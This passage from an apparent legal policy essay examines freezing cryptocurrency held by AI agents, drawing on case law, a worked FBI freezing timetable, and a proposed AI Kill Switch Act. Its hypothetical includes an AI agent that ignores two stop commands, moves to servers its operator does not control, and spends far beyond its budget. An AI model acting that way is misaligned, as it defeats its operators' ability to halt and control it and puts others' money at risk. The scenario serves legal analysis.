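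*Luis* is based on the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer in a criminal case, so it does not release money for groceries or wages, or help an owner contesting only a civil freeze. KindHearts, for example, had no constitutional right to pay its lawyers from blocked funds.

### Money to live on and to keep a business open

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 983(f), lets some owners recover seized property while a civil forfeiture case continues. The owner must have a right to possess the property and enough ties to the community to suggest that it will be available at trial. The owner must also show that the government's possession would cause substantial hardship, such as closing a business, keeping someone from working or leaving them homeless. That hardship must outweigh the risk that the property will disappear.

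However, the statute excludes cash and electronic funds unless they are the assets of a legitimate business. A family whose savings have been seized therefore can't use the statute to recover money for rent, although it could ask for its car back. It isn't clear whether crypto counts as "electronic funds". If it doesn't, individual owners could ask for its release, though the fact that crypto is easy to move would count against them.

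English courts can exclude living and business expenses from an account freezing order from the start. British terrorism sanctions in the 2000s were much harsher on families. *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (2010), a UK Supreme Court case, involved five men whose assets the Treasury had frozen because it suspected them of involvement in terrorism or because the United Nations had listed them. Anyone who gave them money or goods without a license could go to prison. Lord Hope agreed with an earlier judge that the men were effectively "prisoners of the state" and wrote that the effect on their families could be devastating.

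In *M and Others v HM Treasury*, a related case from the same year, wives of listed men could receive state benefits only in a bank account from which they could withdraw £10 in cash for each member of the household. They had to pay for everything else by debit card and send the Treasury a monthly report of their spending, with receipts. The European Union's top court held that EU sanctions law did not cover these benefits because household groceries would be hard to convert into support for terrorism.

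The government had imposed the freezes in *Ahmed* by executive orders under a 1946 statute, which allowed any measures "necessary or expedient" to carry out UN decisions. The UK Supreme Court held that these words were too general to authorize such serious interference with people's rights, and that Parliament would have to authorize it clearly. One order went beyond the UN resolution by covering people whom the Treasury merely had reasonable grounds to suspect. The other gave people on the UN list no effective way to challenge their listing in court.

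The court refused the government's request to delay the effect of the ruling, and Parliament passed an emergency law about two weeks after the judgment. A permanent act followed in December 2010. It let the Treasury freeze a person's assets for 30 days on reasonable suspicion that the person was involved in terrorism, but a longer freeze required reasonable belief. Requiring stronger evidence for a longer freeze was sensible, but the sanctions rules that have since replaced the act accept suspicion for the whole freeze.

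Parliament can still authorize harsh freezes after *Ahmed*. But the decision would make it risky for a minister to use a vaguely worded emergency power to freeze every wallet used by a particular AI model, especially if the order made no allowance for the owners' living costs.

### A wallet holding $2.62 million

Suppose a sole proprietor runs a travel agency whose AI agent takes bookings and pays hotels from a wallet. The wallet holds $2 million in USDC from addresses linked to an investment fraud, $500,000 in customers' deposits, and $120,000 that the owner transferred from a bank account to pay 24 employees at the end of March. Circle can't freeze part of a balance, so any partial release would require a supervised transfer.

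| Rule | What it could release | What the owner would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction for a victim who claims the stolen coins | $620,000 | That the deposits and payroll came from other sources, if the victim disputes it |
| Civil restraint under 983(j) | $620,000, unless the government shows that the owner used this money to hide the $2 million | The sources of the money and the harm to the business |
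| Hardship release under 983(f), after a seizure | The $120,000 payroll, and perhaps money for urgent bookings | That the agency is a legitimate business and meets the hardship conditions |
| The tracing challenge in *Kaley*, after an indictment | Any part of the $2 million that is unconnected to the charge | Invoices and transfers that contradict the government's tracing |
| *Luis*, in a criminal case | Up to $120,000, for a defense lawyer only | That the money is untainted, that the owner needs it to hire the lawyer, and that the fee is reasonable |
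| Exclusion from a UK crypto wallet freezing order | Payroll, living costs and a stated sum for lawyers | A budget, payroll records and the lawyers' estimate |
| OFAC license | Whatever OFAC allows | Why the payment is necessary and who will receive it |

The deposits are harder to classify than the payroll. If the agency's terms say that it holds them in trust, they belong to the customers. A court could return them to the customers or let the agency use them for the promised trips, but the owner could not spend them on a lawyer. If they are ordinary advance payments, they belong to the owner. *Luis* could then cover up to $620,000 instead of $120,000, and the customers' deposits might pay for the owner's defense.

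The figures in the table also assume that no money left the wallet after the fraud. Suppose instead that the agent paid $620,000 to hotels the day before the freeze, leaving exactly $2 million. Spensley (2023) explains in *Untangling Laundered Funds* that legal and illegal money become indistinguishable once they are mixed in one account. The blockchain records only the address's total USDC balance, not which coins went to the hotels, so the court has to choose a rule for deciding which money was spent.

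| Assumption about the payments to hotels | Suspect money left | Clean money left |
|---|---|---|
| The clean money left first | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| The suspect money left first | $1,380,000 | $620,000 |
| Each payment included a proportional share of both | $1,526,718 | $473,282 |

The owner could therefore recover anywhere from nothing to $620,000 on the same facts. In *United States v. Banco Cafetero Panama* (1986), a federal appeals court discussed all three approaches and let the government rely on one that favored it when it had to show only probable cause. A later statute lets the government avoid much of this problem for money in a bank account. If the government sues within a year of the offense, it can forfeit identical funds in the same account. An agent's own wallet may not count as an account at a financial institution.

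Breyer wrote in *Luis* that courts have experience with tracing rules and could use them to separate tainted from untainted money. Howe (2016), in *Pretrial freeze of untainted assets violates the Sixth Amendment right to counsel*, pointed out that this made the decision's practical effect uncertain, because the government can still freeze whatever the tracing rules treat as tainted. The travel agent would benefit from *Luis* under two of the assumptions above but not under the other.

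Even a successful claim may come too late for the employees. If agents seize the coins on March 1 and the owner asks for a hardship release the next day, the agency has 15 days to respond before the owner can go to court. The judge then normally has 30 days to decide, so the ruling could come as late as April 16, more than two weeks after payday. A judge who asked about wages before signing the first order could exclude the $120,000 from it.

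## A worked procedure for freezing suspected AI-controlled funds

Suppose that at 9 p.m. on a Monday, a company called Ostrey Lending tells the FBI that someone has used a leaked password to withdraw about $39.5 million in stablecoins from its exchange account. Server records show that the withdrawals came from an AI agent operated by Kestle Systems, a small company where nobody is answering the phone. Kestle had sent the agent two stop commands that afternoon, but the agent ignored both and moved to servers that Kestle does not control.

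The money has already spread across 300 addresses and two US bank accounts in Kestle's name, which together hold $40 million. The FBI does not yet know that 20 of the addresses belong to businesses and freelancers that the agent paid for computing power and data. Those 20 addresses hold $900,000, of which $540,000 is unrelated to Ostrey.

The timetable below mainly uses the civil forfeiture statute, because investigators have good evidence of a theft but nobody to charge. "Binding" means the Constitution, as the U.S. Supreme Court reads it, requires the safeguard whatever power the government uses. "Some routes" means a statute, a court rule or a regional appeals court requires it for certain freezes. "Analogy" means no American authority requires it here, but a rule for a similar situation supports it.

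| When | Step | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 p.m. | Issuers and banks hold the money at the FBI's request | Probable cause, and no time to reach a judge | Binding if the request makes the hold a government seizure |
| | | The hold ends at noon on Tuesday without a judge's approval | Analogy: the 48-hour limit for emergency wiretaps |
| Midnight | Sworn application by telephone | Disclosure of facts that hurt the government's case | Some routes: lawyers' conduct rules in states such as Utah |
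| Tuesday, 12:30 a.m. | Warrant | A judge finds probable cause for each listed address | Some routes: forfeiture seizures, and OFAC blocks covered by *Al Haramain* |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Restraining order | Evidence that a warning would put the money out of reach | Some routes: Rule 65 and the civil forfeiture statute |
| | | An end date, 14 days away | Some routes: the same two, but not OFAC blocks |
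| | | A way to ask for wages, living costs and legal fees | Analogy: UK account freezing orders |
| Tuesday, noon | Notice and reasons | A reasonable effort to reach every holder | Binding: *Mullane* |
| | | A statement of reasons | Some routes: OFAC must give timely reasons in the western states |
| By Friday | Release of innocent money | An answer to each payee within two business days | Analogy: the Canadian appeal court's call for a way to challenge a freeze |
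| Day 7 | First hearing | A hearing soon enough to help the owner | Binding: *Barchi*, though under *Culley* a timely forfeiture hearing can be enough |
| Day 14 | Lapse or renewal | Stronger evidence for a longer freeze | Some routes: a 90-day order before a forfeiture case |

### The first night

At 10 p.m. the FBI can either ask the two stablecoin issuers and the two banks to hold the money immediately or go to a judge first. Because the coins are still moving and the evidence of theft is good, the FBI asks all four companies at once for a hold, though any of them could refuse an informal request. If the coins had been sitting still for a week, the FBI should have gone to the judge first.

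The U.S. Code (2010) requires a warrant to seize property for civil forfeiture, with a few exceptions, including for emergencies. OFAC could follow the same sequence if the theft had a foreign connection and an executive order covered it.

The FBI also has to choose which addresses to freeze. It can leave out 8 of the 20 payees, who publish their payment addresses on their websites. Listing all 300 addresses would be quicker, but an analyst could find those eight within the hour. They hold $300,000, less than 1% of the total, so little money would escape the freeze even if one of them turns out to be a front for the agent. That leaves 292 addresses to freeze, including those of the other 12 payees, who have $600,000 between them.

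An FBI agent then swears to the facts over the telephone, as Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows. The warrant must identify the property to be seized, so the FBI attaches the list of addresses and bank accounts. It also wants the warrant to cover any address the coins reach later. Going back to the judge for each new address is safer for strangers who receive the coins, but it gives the AI agent time to move the coins again.

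The Ninth Circuit offered some support for a broader warrant when it cited a decision upholding roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another. A judge might therefore approve a rule such as "any address that receives at least $50,000 directly from a listed address", if the FBI reports each addition within 24 hours. The comparison is imperfect because coins can end up with people who aren't suspects, but the $50,000 minimum would spare most suppliers.

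The judge on duty at midnight will probably be a magistrate judge, who can sign a warrant but normally can't grant a restraining order. The prosecutor therefore asks a district judge for that order in the morning.

### The next two weeks

With a warrant, the government could move the coins to its own wallet and skip the restraining order. Moving the coins would protect them if an issuer made a mistake, but the owner would lose the early hearing that comes with a restraining order. The restraining order is the better choice here because the FBI has had only a few hours to check 292 addresses. The warrant should say that it authorizes only a freeze, so that the government can't use it later to avoid the hearing.

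Delaying the notice while investigators look for more money would protect only coins they have not found, since everything they have found is already frozen. They can keep leads on those coins out of the notice and still tell Kestle on Tuesday that the case concerns withdrawals from Ostrey's account. They write to Kestle's registered office and the email addresses in its bank files, send a token to each frozen address, and publish the list online.

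Each of the 12 payees can send the prosecutor an invoice and proof that it did the work. Payees who had no reason to suspect a crime count as innocent owners, so the prosecutor should release their whole balance, not just the part that came from other customers. The restraining order should let the prosecutor release the money without a further hearing, and let a payee go to the judge the next day if the prosecutor refuses.

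The hearing could be on day 7 or as late as day 13. Prosecutors will prefer the later date because it gives them time to line up witnesses. But a shortage of live witnesses is a weak reason to wait, because the U.S. Code lets the judge consider evidence at this hearing that would be inadmissible at trial, such as an agent's summary of what an exchange employee said.

On day 14 the government can let the order lapse, ask for 90 more days or file a forfeiture case. The 90-day order requires stronger evidence, but the statute sets no such test for an order that accompanies a forfeiture complaint. It also bars a court from dismissing the complaint on the ground that the government lacked adequate evidence when it filed. An agency with weak evidence therefore has a reason to file early. The judge can reduce that incentive by asking for the same evidence for either order.

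### If Kestle appears

On Wednesday, Kestle's director reads the notice and calls the prosecutor. Ostrey's head of security had hired Kestle to move the company's reserves to new wallets after the password leaked. The finance office did not know this when it called the FBI. The contract is dated the previous week and lists 280 new addresses, all on the FBI's list. Ostrey confirms the story by evening. Kestle had tried to stop the agent because it was spending far more on computing power than its budget allowed.

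The government no longer has probable cause to believe that anyone stole the reserves, and it should ask the judge to lift the freeze on Thursday instead of waiting for the hearing. The $360,000 that the agent paid to suppliers is a matter for Ostrey and Kestle to settle between themselves.

However, the agent is still running and still has the keys. That puts the money at risk, but it is not a legal ground for keeping the money from its owner. If the issuers and banks only lifted the freeze, Ostrey would have to move the $39.1 million before its contractor's software did. With Ostrey's consent, the issuers could instead burn the coins and issue the same amount to new addresses whose keys the agent has never had. The banks can cancel the agent's login. The judge could approve all of this in the order that ends the freeze.

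### If nobody appears

Now suppose that Kestle is a shell company registered with a stolen identity and that no contract exists. Nobody answers the notice, and no one appears in court on day 7 to oppose the prosecutor. The judge would be wiser to have the FBI agent testify under oath than to renew the freeze in five minutes. The agent could explain how investigators linked the addresses to the theft, which payees they have released, and whom they tried to contact. An independent lawyer could also spend ten hours testing the evidence. That would cost perhaps $5,000, which is little compared with the amount frozen.

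If the government files a forfeiture case on day 14 and posts the notice online the next day, unknown holders have until day 75 to make a claim. The freeze can start within hours, but forfeiture will take at least two and a half months. That delay is about right if the owner might be on a long trip or in a hospital.

Ostrey should file its own claim to the coins in the meantime. If the logs show that no person intended the theft, the government's forfeiture case may fail, but a freeze based on Ostrey's ownership could continue. If neither case is ready by day 14, the restraining order expires and the agent can spend the coins, so Ostrey's lawyers need to start in the first week.

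### How four mistakes would surface

A tired judge might accept an affidavit with no evidence of flight at midnight, but the order would probably not hold up when challenged. Kestle's lawyer can ask the court to end it and demand to know which transfer suggested that anyone was hiding the money. In this case the FBI can point to the coins that moved at 10 p.m. If the last transfer had been nine days earlier, the government would have little evidence beyond the fact that crypto can move quickly. Asking for the 90-day order would not help, because that also requires showing that the money would otherwise become unavailable.

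If the notice gave no reasons, Kestle's director would see a case number and a list of addresses but nothing about Ostrey. He might spend the week collecting tax returns and learn only at the hearing that one contract would have answered the accusation. Courts often excuse a failure to give reasons when the reasons would have changed nothing. Kestle has an unusually good reply because the contract would have ended the freeze within two days, whereas a thief who complained about the same notice would probably lose.

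If the order has no end date, the problem will probably surface on day 15, when Kestle asks an issuer to lift the freeze and the issuer replies that nobody has told it to. The court would then have to treat the order as a preliminary injunction issued without the required hearing or findings, and Kestle could appeal. If nobody appears in court, the coins could stay frozen for months before a clerk notices the omission.

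If third parties have no set way to get their money released, the payees would be hurt first. The 12 suppliers whose funds are frozen have an average of $50,000 at stake, and one of them will miss its payroll on Friday. It is not a party to the case and has no one to call, so it must hire a lawyer to file an emergency motion. A judge would probably release its money quickly and then ask what else the FBI failed to check. Suppliers with less money might just wait, and the court would never hear about them.

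### Would the AI Kill Switch Act's timetable be enough?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, now in the House of Representatives, would set a review timetable for emergency orders against AI systems. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a system after a "covered incident". The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A covered incident includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Kestle's agent might therefore qualify if it ran on a large company's model, even though the loss is below the bill's separate threshold of $100 million in damage.

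The bill covers shutting systems down and does not mention freezing money. Its review clauses work as follows:

- The company has 48 hours after the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime.
- The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
- The company has 60 days after the order to petition the D.C. Circuit.

Parts of this procedure would improve on OFAC's. An owner would get a decision within a week, whereas KindHearts waited about a year for OFAC to acknowledge its letter. Treating silence as a refusal would also help, because the owner could then challenge that refusal in court.

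The timetable would still not be enough for a freeze of property. The 48 hours run from the order, not the notice, so Kestle's director, who learned of the freeze on Wednesday, would have until Thursday morning to find a lawyer and file. Someone who saw the online notice three weeks later would be too late. The payees could not petition at all, because the bill gives that right only to the company that receives the order. The company must tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable, but the bill gives users no way to object.

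A refusal by silence also leaves the owner without reasons. The company has 60 days to petition and can do so on the first day, but the bill does not say when the court must rule or when a shutdown order expires. A large AI company can probably cope with that, since it has lawyers on staff and can ask the court for a stay. For a freeze, Congress would need to count the deadline from when the owner receives notice, let anyone with an interest in the money object, require written reasons, and guarantee a hearing before a judge within 14 days.

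A shutdown might also remove the reason for freezing money without notice. If a company can switch off the only copy of an agent and no person has the keys, no one can move the coins when the notice arrives. Officials who can arrange a shutdown should therefore do that first and tell the judge. The bill's requirement to preserve the system's records would also help, because they may show whether a person told the agent to take the money.

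The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few policy areas with bipartisan support, so a veto is not certain.

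### Is a judge too slow?

The bill lets an official act without a judge, and some of its supporters think AI systems are fast enough to make this necessary. In a July 2026 press release from Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, warned of systems that could soon run cyberattacks "at machine speed". The same worry applies to money. If an agent were sending $100,000 a minute to a place where no one could recover it, waiting two hours for a judge would cost $12 million.

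The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013). A Missouri officer had a suspected drunk driver's blood drawn at a hospital without a warrant. The state argued that such cases are always emergencies because the body steadily destroys the evidence. The Court disagreed and held that officers must get a warrant if they reasonably can without significantly undermining the search. Federal judges have been able to approve warrants by telephone since 1977. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing separately, mentioned warrants that took as little as five minutes and a Kansas county where judges had approved them by email in less than 15 minutes.

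Those figures are too optimistic for Ostrey's case. The evidence in a drunk-driving case is simple enough for a standard form, but a judge would need longer to understand how coins reached 292 addresses. Even in *McNeely*, a local officer testified that a warrant usually took 90 minutes to two hours. The Court also acknowledged that a judge might not be available late at night.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared the loss of blood alcohol evidence to a man carrying bundles of marijuana to a bonfire as officers watch. Burning them all might take him hours, but nobody would expect the police to wait for a warrant while he did it. The comparison fits a wallet better than it fits blood alcohol, which falls gradually and predictably, because an agent can send all the funds at once.

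This is a good argument for the hold at 10 p.m., but existing law already allows a hold in a real emergency. It doesn't do much to justify leaving the judge out afterwards, because a two-hour telephone call does the government no harm once the issuers and banks have stopped the transfers. Calling the judge before the hold need not add much delay either. In the case above, the FBI spent an hour tracing coins and finding the right people at four companies, and a prosecutor could have been calling the duty judge during that hour. The Court made a similar suggestion when it said that one officer could apply for a warrant while another drove the suspect to the hospital.

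Roberts proposed letting officers who have applied for a warrant go ahead without one if the judge has not responded by the time the blood can be drawn. The majority preferred to examine each case on its facts. An official freezing money could still follow Roberts's rule as good practice, since a record of an unanswered call at 9:40 p.m. would help show that there was no time to wait.

The government would have a stronger case if hundreds of agents began stealing at once. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 applications would take one judge 250 hours, or 25 judges ten hours. Prosecutors could reduce that by putting all the addresses from one theft into a single application. Congress could also require more judges to be on call and let a hold last for 48 hours during such an attack. Both measures would deal with the shortage of judges without letting officials keep money frozen for weeks on their own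 decision.
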